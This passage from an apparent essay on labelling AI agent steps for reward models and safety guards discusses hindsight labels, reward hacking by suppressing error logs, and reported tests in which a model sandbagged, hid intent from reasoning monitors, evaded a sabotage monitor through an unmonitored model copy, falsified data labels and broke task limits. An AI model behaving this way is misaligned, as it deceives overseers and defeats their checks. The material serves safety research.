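Even when graders agree on whose rules count, they may pass a harmful step because nothing seems wrong with it yet. Sometimes a single step does all the damage, but nobody can see it at the time. The deleted customer record, for example, turned out a year later to have held the only proof of a warranty. In other cases, several steps cause harm only in combination. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose a confidential file.

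Waiting before grading helps much more when a step's harm is delayed than when the harm comes from a combination of steps. A grader who returns to the deleted record after a year knows which step to mark, but one who returns to the exposed file knows only that something went wrong and might blame the move, the link or neither.

### Three acceptable steps and one leak

In a variant of the earlier case of the stranger and the parcel, the agent confirms that the parcel has arrived, then names the collection point, then mentions that the customer has booked to collect it at six on Thursday. The shop's rules allow the agent to give out each of these details. Together they tell the stranger where and when to find her. If a PRM gives each step 0.98, multiplying the scores gives

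0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.94

which is what three sound lines of algebra would get. Here, though, sound steps don't guarantee a sound whole, so a score of 0.94 means only that each message was probably acceptable.

A PRM takes the whole prefix as input, so it could in principle detect the problem at the third message. If it scored that message 0.05 because of what the stranger already knew, the product would fall to about 0.05. But the PRM will learn to do this only if graders judged the third message in light of the first two, and a grader who checks each message separately against a list of permitted disclosures has no reason to do so. The labels would also depend on the order of the messages. If the agent had mentioned the time before the place, the message about the place would be labeled bad. If the stranger wrote from three different addresses, the messages would be in three separate trajectories,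 and no prefix would contain them all.

Grading every combination of steps separately is impractical, since a trajectory of 30 steps contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Graders therefore have to read the whole trajectory and notice which steps could cause harm together.

A problem can also be discovered late. SBS News (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, a government health-insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that OpenAI learned of it in August. The step didn't change in between, but a label assigned in July could have reflected only what OpenAI knew then. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study side effects, and they record how long they followed each patient. A step label could also include the follow-up time, so that readers don't mistake "no known harm after two months" for "harmless".

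### Labels assigned with the ending in view

A grader assigns a hindsight label to a step after seeing what happened later. Rollout labels also depend on later events, but they are based on the number of successes over many sampled endings. A hindsight grader reads one ending and works back to the steps that led to it.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, use such labels to train a guard that, like StepGuard, checks each action before an agent carries it out. In their view, earlier guards learned whether an action is unsafe but not when to step in. For every unsafe trajectory, they record three points:

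- the signal s, the first step at which the risk is visible from the prefix;
- the boundary b, the step that breaks the rules;
- the last preventable step h, the latest one at which stepping in still prevents the harm.

These always satisfy s ≤ b ≤ h. If nothing gives the violation away in advance, s equals b.

At each step, the guard can let the agent continue, ask a question or stop the action. The table applies the rewards that Gu and colleagues used to an invented case in which s = 3, b = 5 and h = 6. A supplier has asked the shop for last month's sales totals, and the shop's rules forbid moving customer data out of its systems.

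| Step | What the agent does | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the supplier's request | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | Opens the sales report | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Exports customers' names and addresses along with the totals | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Names the exported file after the supplier | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 5 | Copies the file to an outside folder | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | Sends the supplier a link to the folder | −1 | −1 | +1 |
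| 7 | Reports that the task is done | none | none | none |

The guard loses a point for asking at step 2, because nothing yet distinguishes the agent's work from an ordinary report. At steps 3 and 4, asking is the best response, since there may be an innocent explanation. At step 5 the agent is about to break the rule, and asking scores zero. At step 6, asking loses as many points as letting the link go out. If there were more steps between the violation and the last chance to prevent the harm, asking at those steps would lose half a point. Gu and colleagues leave step 7 out of training because the guard can no longer prevent anything.

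They also compare the guard's responses only with other responses to the same prefix:

advantage = reward − average reward of the other responses to that prefix

Suppose the guard judges step 4 four times, asking once, stopping once and continuing twice. The reward is 1 for asking, 0.5 for stopping and −1 each time it continues, so asking has an advantage of 1.5, stopping 0.83 and continuing −1.17. If the guard rightly continues at step 2 and then misses the violation at step 5, the later mistake does not count against step 2, as it would with a single reward for the whole run.

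These labels mark the correct action for a guard, which is slightly different from grading the agent. The guard earns a point for asking at step 3, whether the export was a mistake or only looked like one. A developer training the agent on the same data would have to decide whether it was a mistake.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the complete trajectory and proposes labels for the three points and a description of what went wrong. A second model sees only the prefix and the proposed label, and accepts, revises or rejects the label. A program checks that any quoted evidence appears in the prefix and that the label doesn't refer to future events. Gu and colleagues don't mention any human review when they describe these checks.

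The second model is meant to catch labelling errors, and hiding the ending from it is sensible, because a labeller who knows that the addresses leaked will probably find the export at step 3 more suspicious than one who doesn't. But the second model still sees the proposed label, which is a clue to the ending. A stricter test would ask a grader who had seen neither the ending nor the label to say where the danger became visible. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the step where danger becomes visible is subjective, and they measure the guard's timing against h instead.

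The paper offers one piece of evidence that its labels put h, the step where harm occurs, in the right place. If the labels put h too early, some alarms raised in time would count as late, and the share of unsafe trajectories caught in time would fall well below the share caught at all. The two shares differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of the 14 guards tested. However, this check can't detect labels that put h too late, because alarms raised after the real harm would then count as timely and the two shares would match even more closely.

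Gu and colleagues summarise each guard's performance with Youden's J:

J = share of unsafe trajectories flagged + share of safe trajectories not flagged − 1

On the paper's scale, a guard that flags everything, nothing or a random selection scores 0, and a perfect guard scores 100. The 4-billion-parameter StepSafe scored 53.0 over five benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for StepGuard, the best of the earlier open guards. StepSafe flagged 20.0% of safe trajectories, and its score implies that it flagged 73.0% of unsafe ones. Four large commercial models scored between 55.7 and 66.6 without this training.

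J does not reflect timing, because an alarm counts even if it comes after the harm. On a measure that accounts for timing, StepSafe failed to raise an alarm by step h in 27.6% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 32.7% for StepGuard. Some of that improvement may have little to do with the staged rewards. When Gu and colleagues replaced them with a simple reward for correctly deciding whether to intervene, in an otherwise similar training run, J was 41.0 instead of 41.2, so the staged rewards hardly changed how well the guard told safe trajectories from unsafe ones. They had a modest effect on when it stepped in, raising the share of unsafe trajectories in which its first stop fell exactly on the boundary from 26.5% to 30.7%.

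### Trajectories with no clear turning point

People were more involved in labeling the data for another guard, DreamGuard. Lin and colleagues mark the first hazard step, the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if the agent carried it out. One of their four benchmarks, SafetyDrift, came with step labels, which they audited. For the other three, GPT-5.1 proposed a step, two people reviewed it independently, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The reviewers agreed on the exact step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and to within one step in 89.6% to 95.1%. That is good agreement for a hard question, although seeing the same suggestion from the model may have made the reviewers more likely to agree.

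Sometimes the reviewers could not reliably identify the first hazard step. Lin and colleagues kept these trajectories when measuring whether a guard raised an alarm at all, but omitted them when measuring how early it did so. The omission is understandable, because timing can't be scored without a reference step, but the omitted trajectories are unlikely to be typical. Under the instructions, the first hazard step must be an action that "independently crosses" the safety boundary, and when harm comes from a combination of steps, there may be no such action. The timing scores may therefore exclude many of the cases in which timing is hardest to judge.

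Leaving out trajectories with no clear hazard step can distort the reported rate of early intervention. Suppose 20 of 100 unsafe trajectories have no clear hazard step, and a guard steps in early in 60 of the other 80. The reported rate, which excludes the 20 unclear cases, is 75%. The true rate is 60% if the guard was too late in all 20, and 80% if it was early in all of them. Readers can work out this range if researchers report how many trajectories they omitted. Gu and colleagues similarly drop a trajectory from the timing scores if their labelling model can't support the benchmark's "unsafe" label.

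DreamGuard also learns from labels that Lin and colleagues calculate backwards from the hazard. If the hazard is at step T, a step t that comes one to three steps earlier gets

label = exp(−(T − t − 1) / 1.5)

If a hazard occurs at step 6, steps 5, 4 and 3 get risk labels of 1, 0.51 and 0.26, and steps 1 and 2 get 0. Because the label depends only on distance from the hazard, telling a customer the shop's opening hours at step 5 would get the full label of 1, while step 2 would get 0 even if it was crucial preparation for the hazard. This may be good enough for a guard, which only has to detect that a hazard is near. But a policy model trained on the same labels could learn to avoid harmless actions that often happen to come just before a hazard.

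On SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard stepped in before the hazard in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories, by 3.63 steps on average. It raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. On ASSE-Security, which consists mainly of immediate hazards, it stepped in early only 34.8% of the time. Immediate hazards give less warning, and DreamGuard had also trained on SafetyDrift and set its alarm thresholds there. The SafetyDrift test looks small, too. The detection percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 27, which would make 96.3% equal to 26 trajectories. (The timing figures for most of the competing guards fit 31 trajectories instead, so the comparison may not be exact.)

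A guard can also score well for early intervention just by raising more alarms. Without its first stage of training, DreamGuard intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe ASSE-Security trajectories, nearly twice as often as the full version, but it also flagged 92.0% of the safe ones.

### How early graders see harm coming

Recognising delayed harm in a finished trajectory is easier than anticipating it, and several tests measure only recognition. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 artificial trajectories, averaging about nine turns, of which 497 are unsafe. In some of them, an early part establishes something reusable, such as a permission, that the agent misuses much later. Graders see the complete trajectory and decide whether the agent acted safely, and there are no labels for individual steps.

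Five researchers audited the whole set, with two checking each trajectory. They changed the verdict on only 5 trajectories but corrected 165 of the more detailed labels, which record where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The automatic process that built the benchmark was evidently more accurate on verdicts than on the detailed labels.

Among the graders, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 76.7%, although nearly a third of its alarms were false. It was right 96% of the time on the subset with delayed triggers, so a capable model seems to handle them well once it can read the whole trajectory. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, two guards designed mainly for conversations, were right 10% and 0% of the time on that subset.

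When asked to choose the source of the risk from eight categories, however, GPT-5.4 was right only 33.6% of the time. Three people who labelled 50 of the trajectories matched the audited answer 84.7% of the time, so the question isn't too vague to answer. AgentDoG, a small model trained to diagnose such trajectories, did better than GPT-5.4 but reached only 46.8%.

This matters for hindsight labels because Li and colleagues define the source as the earliest factor that made the situation unsafe. The source is a category rather than a step number, so the test doesn't measure step labelling directly. But a model that can't tell whether the trouble began with the user, a web page or a tool will probably also have difficulty marking the step where it began. GPT-5.6, which labelled the data for StepSafe, is newer and may do better.

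*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also judges whole trajectories. It distinguishes evidence that is sparse, delayed, or compositional, meaning that steps which look safe individually become dangerous together. The system compresses the trajectory into a fixed set of 16 vectors, then judges the original text with these vectors as a guide. On LongSafety, a set of multi-turn conversations, its safety rate fell only from 79% to 76% as the conversations grew longer, while the rate for MAGE, which keeps a running memory, fell from 78% to 55%.

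Hong and colleagues suggest that a running memory may overwrite weak early clues before their importance is clear. That is plausible, but TRACE has an advantage that a guard in live use would lack, because it compresses the trajectory with all of it available, whereas MAGE has to select what to store as the trajectory unfolds. TRACE is trained on one label per trajectory, so it provides no labels for individual steps.

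*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests anticipation more directly. In one of its examples, the harm appears later and depends on a combination of steps. An agent sets up a graphics program that depends on a particular driver, and later plans to install a newer driver for a different job. The update is ordinary maintenance, but it would break the earlier setup.

To train a guard for such cases, they simulated trajectories and cut them at important decision points. GPT-5.5 labelled each prefix safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened next. This produced 75,180 training examples. The guard, called Vanguard, first writes a forecast and then judges the prefix with the forecast in view. During training, each forecast earns

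reward = 0.5 × similarity to what happened + 0.5 × usefulness for the verdict

where usefulness is the average reward of the verdicts that the guard reaches with that forecast. Both halves proved necessary. With either one alone, harmful behaviour got through more often and the guard also disrupted many more harmless tasks.

Xiong and colleagues then limited how much of each run the guard could see. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent still did something harmful.

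| Part of the run visible to Vanguard | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% | 43.2% |
| First 25% | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% | 28.0% |
| First 50% | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% | 17.5% |
| First 75% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 15.1% | 12.1% |
| All | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |

When the guard saw only the first quarter of a run, it prevented about a third of the harm, and it needed to see much more to prevent most of it. On AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent follows instructions hidden in the material it reads, seeing the first quarter hardly helped, perhaps because the agent had often not yet reached that material. On LPS-Bench, which tests the planning of long computer tasks, seeing the first quarter prevented more harm, but half the runs still ended badly.

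The researchers also tested the guard with a summary of the true future, which no guard could have in practice. Average attack success was 12.3% without any forecast at the moment of judging, 7.2% with forecasts, and 5.2% with the true summary. The forecasts therefore provided most of the benefit of perfect knowledge of the future. The guard still misjudged some runs with the true summary, so better forecasts alone would not be enough. All of Vanguard's training labels came from one model and from simulated runs, and the researchers' account of how they made the labels doesn't compare them with human ones.

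### Showing graders the consequences

People who grade an AI system's work usually do so immediately, so they have to guess its consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the system's own words influence this guess. A model trained on immediate ratings can earn a higher rating by raising people's expectations, even if they end up worse off. The paper proposes simulating what would plausibly happen next and showing it to the evaluator before asking for a grade.

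Suppose a customer wants a waterproof coat and, based on the information available to the shop's agent, a certain coat has a 30% chance of being waterproof. Buying a waterproof coat is worth +1 to her, buying one that leaks −1, and buying nothing 0. The agent can admit that it doesn't know, in which case she buys nothing, or it can praise the coat so convincingly that she becomes 95% sure it is waterproof.

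| | Admits it doesn't know | Praises the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Value she expects immediately | 0 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Average value after simulated use | 0 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

Immediate grades favour the sales talk because it changes what the customer believes. It doesn't change how often the coat leaks in the simulation, so grades based on simulated hindsight favour the honest answer. The theory in *RLHS* is based on this separation between what the customer believes and what actually happens. Liang and colleagues show that grades based on later observations reduce the incentive to mislead, and that this can hold even when the AI system simulates those observations itself.

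In an online study of assistants that advise customers, people who used an assistant trained with simulated hindsight were more successful in reaching their goals than people who used one trained on immediate feedback, and they gave it higher satisfaction ratings. This is encouraging because the training used only simulated consequences.

The method grades an interaction as a whole, so a developer who wants step labels must still work out which message misled the customer. It also suits harms that are easy to imagine and quick to appear, such as a coat that leaks in the first rain. A simulation that ends after a week won't show the harm of deleting a record that someone needs a year later. A simulator that wrongly assigns a 95% probability to the coat being waterproof will reproduce the same misleading value of 0.90.

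### Whether hindsight can train foresight

Supporters of hindsight labels propose labeling old trajectories once their consequences are known, then training a PRM to predict those labels from the prefix. The PRM could then flag new steps before any harm occurred. DreamGuard and Vanguard both work roughly this way, and their results show that it is possible to some extent.

What a PRM learns from such labels is

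predicted risk = probability that someone later records a harm, given the prefix

and this differs from the risk of harm in two ways. To begin with, the prefix may not contain anything that sets the harmful cases apart. Suppose that the shop's agent has deleted 1,000 apparent duplicates, that all the deletions looked alike, and that 20 of them destroyed a document that someone later needed. A PRM trained on perfect hindsight labels would learn a risk of 2% for every deletion. More examples of the same kind would make the 2% more precise without revealing which records to keep.

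Gu and colleagues built this situation into part of their training data by writing 512 unsafe trajectories, each with a safe twin that is identical until the boundary, where a single detail such as a permission or a recipient differs. The guard should let the agent continue through all the shared steps, because an alarm there would also halt the safe twin. The safe and unsafe versions in ATBench also share their earlier context and differ in what the agent does at the critical point. In such pairs, a bad ending doesn't justify marking the earlier steps as wrong.

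An average risk can still be useful. If losing a document is as bad as asking 100 unnecessary questions, a 2% risk of losing it is as bad as asking two, so the agent should ask before every deletion. The agent can learn this sensible habit from hindsight labels even though they can't identify the dangerous record.

That benefit depends on the shop discovering the losses. If it discovers only 5 of the 20 destroyed documents, the other 15 deletions enter the training data as correct steps. The PRM then learns a risk of 0.5%, the expected harm of deleting falls to half the burden of asking a question, and the agent deletes without asking. Collecting more labels in the same way would only bring the PRM's estimate closer to this wrong figure.

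Simulation can supply some of the missing harms, but only those that somebody thought to simulate. Xiong and colleagues started from a list of risks and kept only trajectories that matched the intended risk. Gu and colleagues added examples of rare violations, including some that their guard had missed, but environmental harm was still almost absent from their data. A guard trained on such data might recognise an unfamiliar harm that resembles a familiar one, but its score on simulated tests is weak evidence of how well it detects harms that neither the simulator nor the test includes.

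Labels assigned in hindsight can therefore train a grader to foresee harms that people eventually discovered or simulated, provided that those harms left some sign in the prefix. Developers can loosen both limits by keeping trajectories longer and relabeling them when complaints arrive, and by giving the grader more than one conversation to read. A grader that sees every recent message about the same order could notice that three strangers had each asked for one part of a customer's whereabouts. However, letting it read more of the shop's customer correspondence carries its own privacy risk. Neither measure helps if no one ever discovers the harm, because the step then keeps its good label.

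## Deception and other facts the grader cannot see

A grader can also miss facts that someone knew or a log recorded at the time. Suppose the shop's agent writes to a customer, "I've checked with the warehouse, and the coat is sold out." The record may leave out the stock query, so the grader can't tell whether the agent checked. It may include the result, but as a warehouse code the grader can't read. Or the grader may understand that the coat was in stock and still not know whether the agent misread the result or lied to sell a more expensive coat. The grader is missing an event in the first case, knowledge in the second and the agent's intention in the third. A better log helps most with missing events and least with intentions.

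### Failures missing from the record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when people train an agent by comparing its trajectories but see only part of what it did. In their model, s is what really happened and o is what the grader sees, such as the lines of a log. The grader forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what might have happened and estimates the trajectory's value by averaging over that belief:

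G_obs(s) = sum over every possible s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here G is the true value of a trajectory, and G_obs is the grader's estimate of it. The grader prefers the trajectory with the higher estimate, and does so more reliably when the difference between the two estimates is larger. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary training then favours the policy model with the highest average G_obs, meaning the one whose work looks best to the grader.

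The estimate can be wrong in either direction. Overestimation is G_obs − G when that is positive, and underestimation is G − G_obs when that is positive. Lang and colleagues use these to define two ways in which one policy model can be worse than another:

- It shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its average G_obs are both higher.
- It shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its average true value are both lower.

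Overjustification means giving up too much to inform the grader. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's.

Both can happen with step labels. Suppose the shop's payment system prints an error when a refund fails and nothing when one succeeds. The grader labels each refund with the probability that it succeeded, and gives 70% when no message appears.

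| What happened | What the grader sees | True value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fails, agent leaves the error in the log | Error | 0 | 0 |
| Refund fails, agent suppresses the error | Nothing | 0 | 0.7 |
| Refund works | Nothing | 1 | 0.7 |
| Refund works, agent makes the customer confirm it in writing | Confirmation | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last true value is 0.9 because of the trouble to the customer. If half of all refunds fail, the agent's habits have these average results:

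| Habit | Label | True value | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Suppresses errors | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Leaves errors visible, asks for confirmations | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppresses errors, asks for confirmations | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 |

Compared with leaving errors visible, suppressing them is deceptive inflation and asking for confirmations is overjustification, and the agent that does both gets the best labels.

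Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must appear under certain conditions. They compare a policy model that has the highest possible true value but doesn't look best to the grader with one that looks best but doesn't have the highest true value. If what happened fully determines what the grader sees, the best-looking model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The reason is visible in an identity that follows from the definitions:

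average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation

The best-looking model has a higher average G_obs but a lower average G. It must therefore have higher overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or lower underestimation, which is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the problem, and it doesn't apply when the truly best model also looks best. It also assumes that the grader doesn't know the policy model's habits. If the grader knew them exactly and reasoned perfectly, its estimates would be right on average, and the policy model would gain nothing by hiding errors. For a customer-service agent, the most important omission is that observations in this model depend only on the state of the environment, not on what the agent says about it. Much of what a grader reads at the shop is the agent's own account, which gives the agent another way to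 influence the grader's belief.

Lang and colleagues consider feedback on whole trajectories. Their argument also applies to steps if the developer's true goal is the sum of the correct step labels and training maximises the sum of the grader's labels, because the identity holds for that sum too. It doesn't apply directly to other goals, as in the case of the stranger and the parcel, where acceptable steps together caused a leak. If the developer multiplies step labels instead, a visible failure reduces the score to zero, while a hidden one labelled 0.7 reduces it by only 30%. A grader with hindsight could correct the 0.7 after the customer complained, but a PRM guiding the agent at the time would already have used it.

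In simulations, Lang and colleagues trained an agent to install software while a simulated grader read its log. The agent could redirect error messages so that they never reached the log. It learned to do so when the grader wasn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, and it switched to honest logging at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted. The researchers then gave the training method an accurate model of the grader's beliefs. In three of four settings, the agent learned the best action, which it had failed to learn with ordinary training, though the researchers put one of the three successes down to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the feedback contained no information about how much the grader would have minded the suppression itself.

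### Claims the grader lacks the knowledge to check

A complete log doesn't help a grader who can't interpret it. Suppose a customer with an allergy asks whether a coat's waterproof coating contains a certain group of chemicals. The agent quotes the manufacturer's data sheet and says no. A chemist would notice that one of the listed compounds belongs to that group, but a grader who doesn't know chemistry can't tell which answer the data sheet supports, and so labels the step by how plausible the agent sounds.

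This gap is fairly easy to measure, unlike a missing event. The developer can give experts a random sample of steps that ordinary graders have labelled. If ordinary graders passed 95 of 100 technical claims and experts reject 12 of those 95, about one in eight of the passes is wrong. The developer can then send that type of claim to experts in future. But an expert who finds the mistake in the allergy advice still can't tell whether the agent knew about it.

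### The same words, honest or deceptive

A statement is deceptive if the speaker uses it to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. Whether it is deceptive therefore depends on what the speaker believes, while its accuracy depends on the facts. The sentence "the coat is sold out" can be true or false, and in either case it may or may not be deceptive.

| The coat is really | The agent takes it to be | Accurate? | Deceptive? |
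|---|---|---|---|
| Sold out | Sold out | Yes | No |
| In stock | Sold out, after misreading the database | No | No |
| In stock | In stock, but wants to sell a dearer coat | No | Yes |
| Sold out, though the database is out of date | In stock, but wants to sell a dearer coat | Yes | Yes |

One label can't record both whether a statement is accurate and whether it is deceptive. A developer who marks every inaccurate statement as deceptive will punish honest mistakes and miss cases where the agent lied but happened to be right. True statements can also mislead. For example, an agent that says "I've been in touch with the warehouse" may have contacted it only about a different order.

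It is debatable whether a language model believes anything in the way a person does. For labelling, a developer could instead rely on how the agent acts elsewhere. If it tells one customer that a coat is sold out and a minute later reserves the same coat for another, it is acting as though the coat is in stock. Lang and colleagues avoid the issue by defining deceptive inflation only by the agent's effect on the grader's estimates. This definition lets developers measure deceptive inflation wherever the true state is known, but it would also cover an agent that suppresses all messages only because the scripts it learned from did so.

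Suppose now that a grader has 100 identical transcripts in which the agent says the coat is sold out, and that a share p of them is deceptive. The grader has no basis for treating any of them differently. If the grader calls each one deceptive with probability a, the expected share of errors is

error = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p

The error is a straight line in a, so it is lowest when the grader calls everything honest (a = 0) or everything deceptive (a = 1). The minimum error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If p = 0.2, calling everything honest is 80% accurate but catches no lies. Out of 100 transcripts, calling everything deceptive catches all 20 lies but also accuses 80 honest agents. A label of 0.2 is a fair summary of the group, but it gives every transcript the same number. Adding graders or using a more capable model doesn't help unless they have information that the transcript leaves out.

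OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told it to underperform. The share of wrong answers thus rose from 15.2% to 31.1%. If the model would have got the original 15.2% wrong anyway, about half of its wrong answers were honest mistakes and half were deliberate. A grader who saw only that an answer was wrong would misjudge the reason about half the time.

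More information lowers the grader's minimum number of errors only if it helps distinguish deceptive cases from honest ones. Suppose the shop adds database results to the 100 transcripts. In 25 of them, the agent had just seen that the coat was available. Of these, 18 are deceptive, compared with 2 of the other 75. A grader who marks the 25 as deceptive and the rest as honest now makes 7 + 2 = 9 errors instead of 20. The grader could also record that the agent's statement contradicts a result it had just received. That label is correct for all 25 and requires no judgment about intentions.

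### Whether written reasoning reveals intentions

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a grader who reads it might learn why the agent called the coat sold out. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews tests of faithfulness. In one, researchers suggest a wrong answer in the question and check whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. In another, they replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

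Models often fail these tests. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. It adds that reasoning models are still more faithful than other models. A grader who assumed that an unmentioned hint had no influence would miss most such cases. Even true reasoning can be hard to use. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, since a model may appear faithful and yet omit a key factor. The shop's agent might write that the more expensive coat is warmer, which is true and may have been one of its reasons, but leave out that it also earns a bonus.

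When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In the tests described in the system card, a monitoring model saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both, and had to judge what Astra had done. OpenAI scored the monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it passed, so a monitor that passes everything scores zero. When it saw only the reasoning, the monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. In two of the tests, it scored lower even when the reasoning was equally long. In those tests, a change to the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave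 a justification that looked independent of the change.

Astra is also better at writing the reasoning it is asked for. When OpenAI gave instructions about the style or content of the reasoning, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time in reasoning roughly 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the dangerous-knowledge test and hide it, a monitor that read the reasoning caught under 11% of the sabotaged answers, but nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

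In most of these tests OpenAI told Astra to hide something, so the results show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also found Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. In one test, however, OpenAI did not ask Astra to hide anything. It told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks.

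Long reasoning is still hard to hide. OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor with access to everything always detected it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about steps that need a lot of working out than about simple ones, such as saying that a coat is sold out. Models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems this way that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy Astra's architecture and extend it until models' reasoning was completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

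A grader who reads the reasoning can still settle some cases that the actions leave open. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on what it could attack. In the runs most likely to lead to a violation, Astra always considered the limits in its reasoning, and it often went on to break them. It sometimes treated an automated message as permission after noting that the message was automated. A grader who saw only the actions might have thought these steps came from a misunderstanding. Even with the reasoning, Astra's intention isn't fully clear, because it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

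### What fuller logs and independent checks can find

A fuller log works well when the problem is that the grader's record is missing an event. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding task and secret instructions to sabotage a service, for example by switching off monitoring. A program then checked the service to see whether the sabotage had worked, so the true label didn't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. A monitor designed for this test, with access to the whole trajectory, missed almost none of the successful sabotage, while one that had only the reasoning missed much more.

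In one of the rare misses, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored copy of a model and described this as a permitted, limited test alongside its real work. The log contained every event, but the monitor accepted Astra's explanation. The results were worse for deliberate underperformance, where the only thing wrong with a step may be the reason for it. On an internal coding benchmark, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught fewer than half of the cases, and 2.1% when the model was also told to avoid detection. On the dangerous-knowledge questions, it caught almost none. OpenAI could identify deliberate underperformance only because it had run the same questions with and without the secret instruction, a comparison that a developer labelling ordinary transcripts does not have.

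A grader can also check an agent's claims against a source that the agent doesn't control. The shop could query the stock database itself or ask the payment provider whether a refund went through. DataPRM does something similar when it runs its own code to inspect the data. These labels are only as accurate as the outside source, so an out-of-date stock database will lead the grader to mark honest agents as deceptive.

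Checks like these can show that a claim is false, but they show a motive only when the circumstances vary in a revealing way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate labels would cause harm, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. If the false labels had been random slips, about 34 of those runs should have contained some. The difference suggests that Astra could label the data correctly and sometimes chose not to. However, Apollo warned against reading much into the low rates because Astra so often wrote that it might be in a test.

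At a rate of 17 in 10,000, a developer who checked 100 random runs would have an 84% chance of finding no false labels (0.9983¹⁰⁰). Asking the agent can't replace checking, because in response to some of Apollo's follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

### Labels predicted from activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A developer who runs the model can record them, and they might contain signs of deception that the text doesn't. They depend only on the model's parameters and the text it has processed, so a model that reads the same text twice will have the same activations, apart from rounding. Identical transcripts can therefore differ in their honesty only if they come from different models or if the grader's copy omits something that shaped the answer, such as hidden instructions.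 Activations can reveal the effect of whatever was omitted. They may also help when the grader has the full text, because no grader can work out from the text alone what the model computed.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, used activations to predict step labels for agents that type commands into a computer. Just before the agent writes a step, they take the list of activations h from one layer of the model and calculate

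probability that the step is harmful = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Researchers call this a linear probe. The table compares the probe's accuracy with that of the best of nine graders that read the text. The nine included large commercial models and two dedicated guards.

| Agent's model | Test steps | Harmful steps | Probe | Best text grader |
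|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 469 | 241 | 99.15% | 96.16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 236 | 78 | 97.46% | 94.92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86 | 14 | 95.35% | 89.53% |

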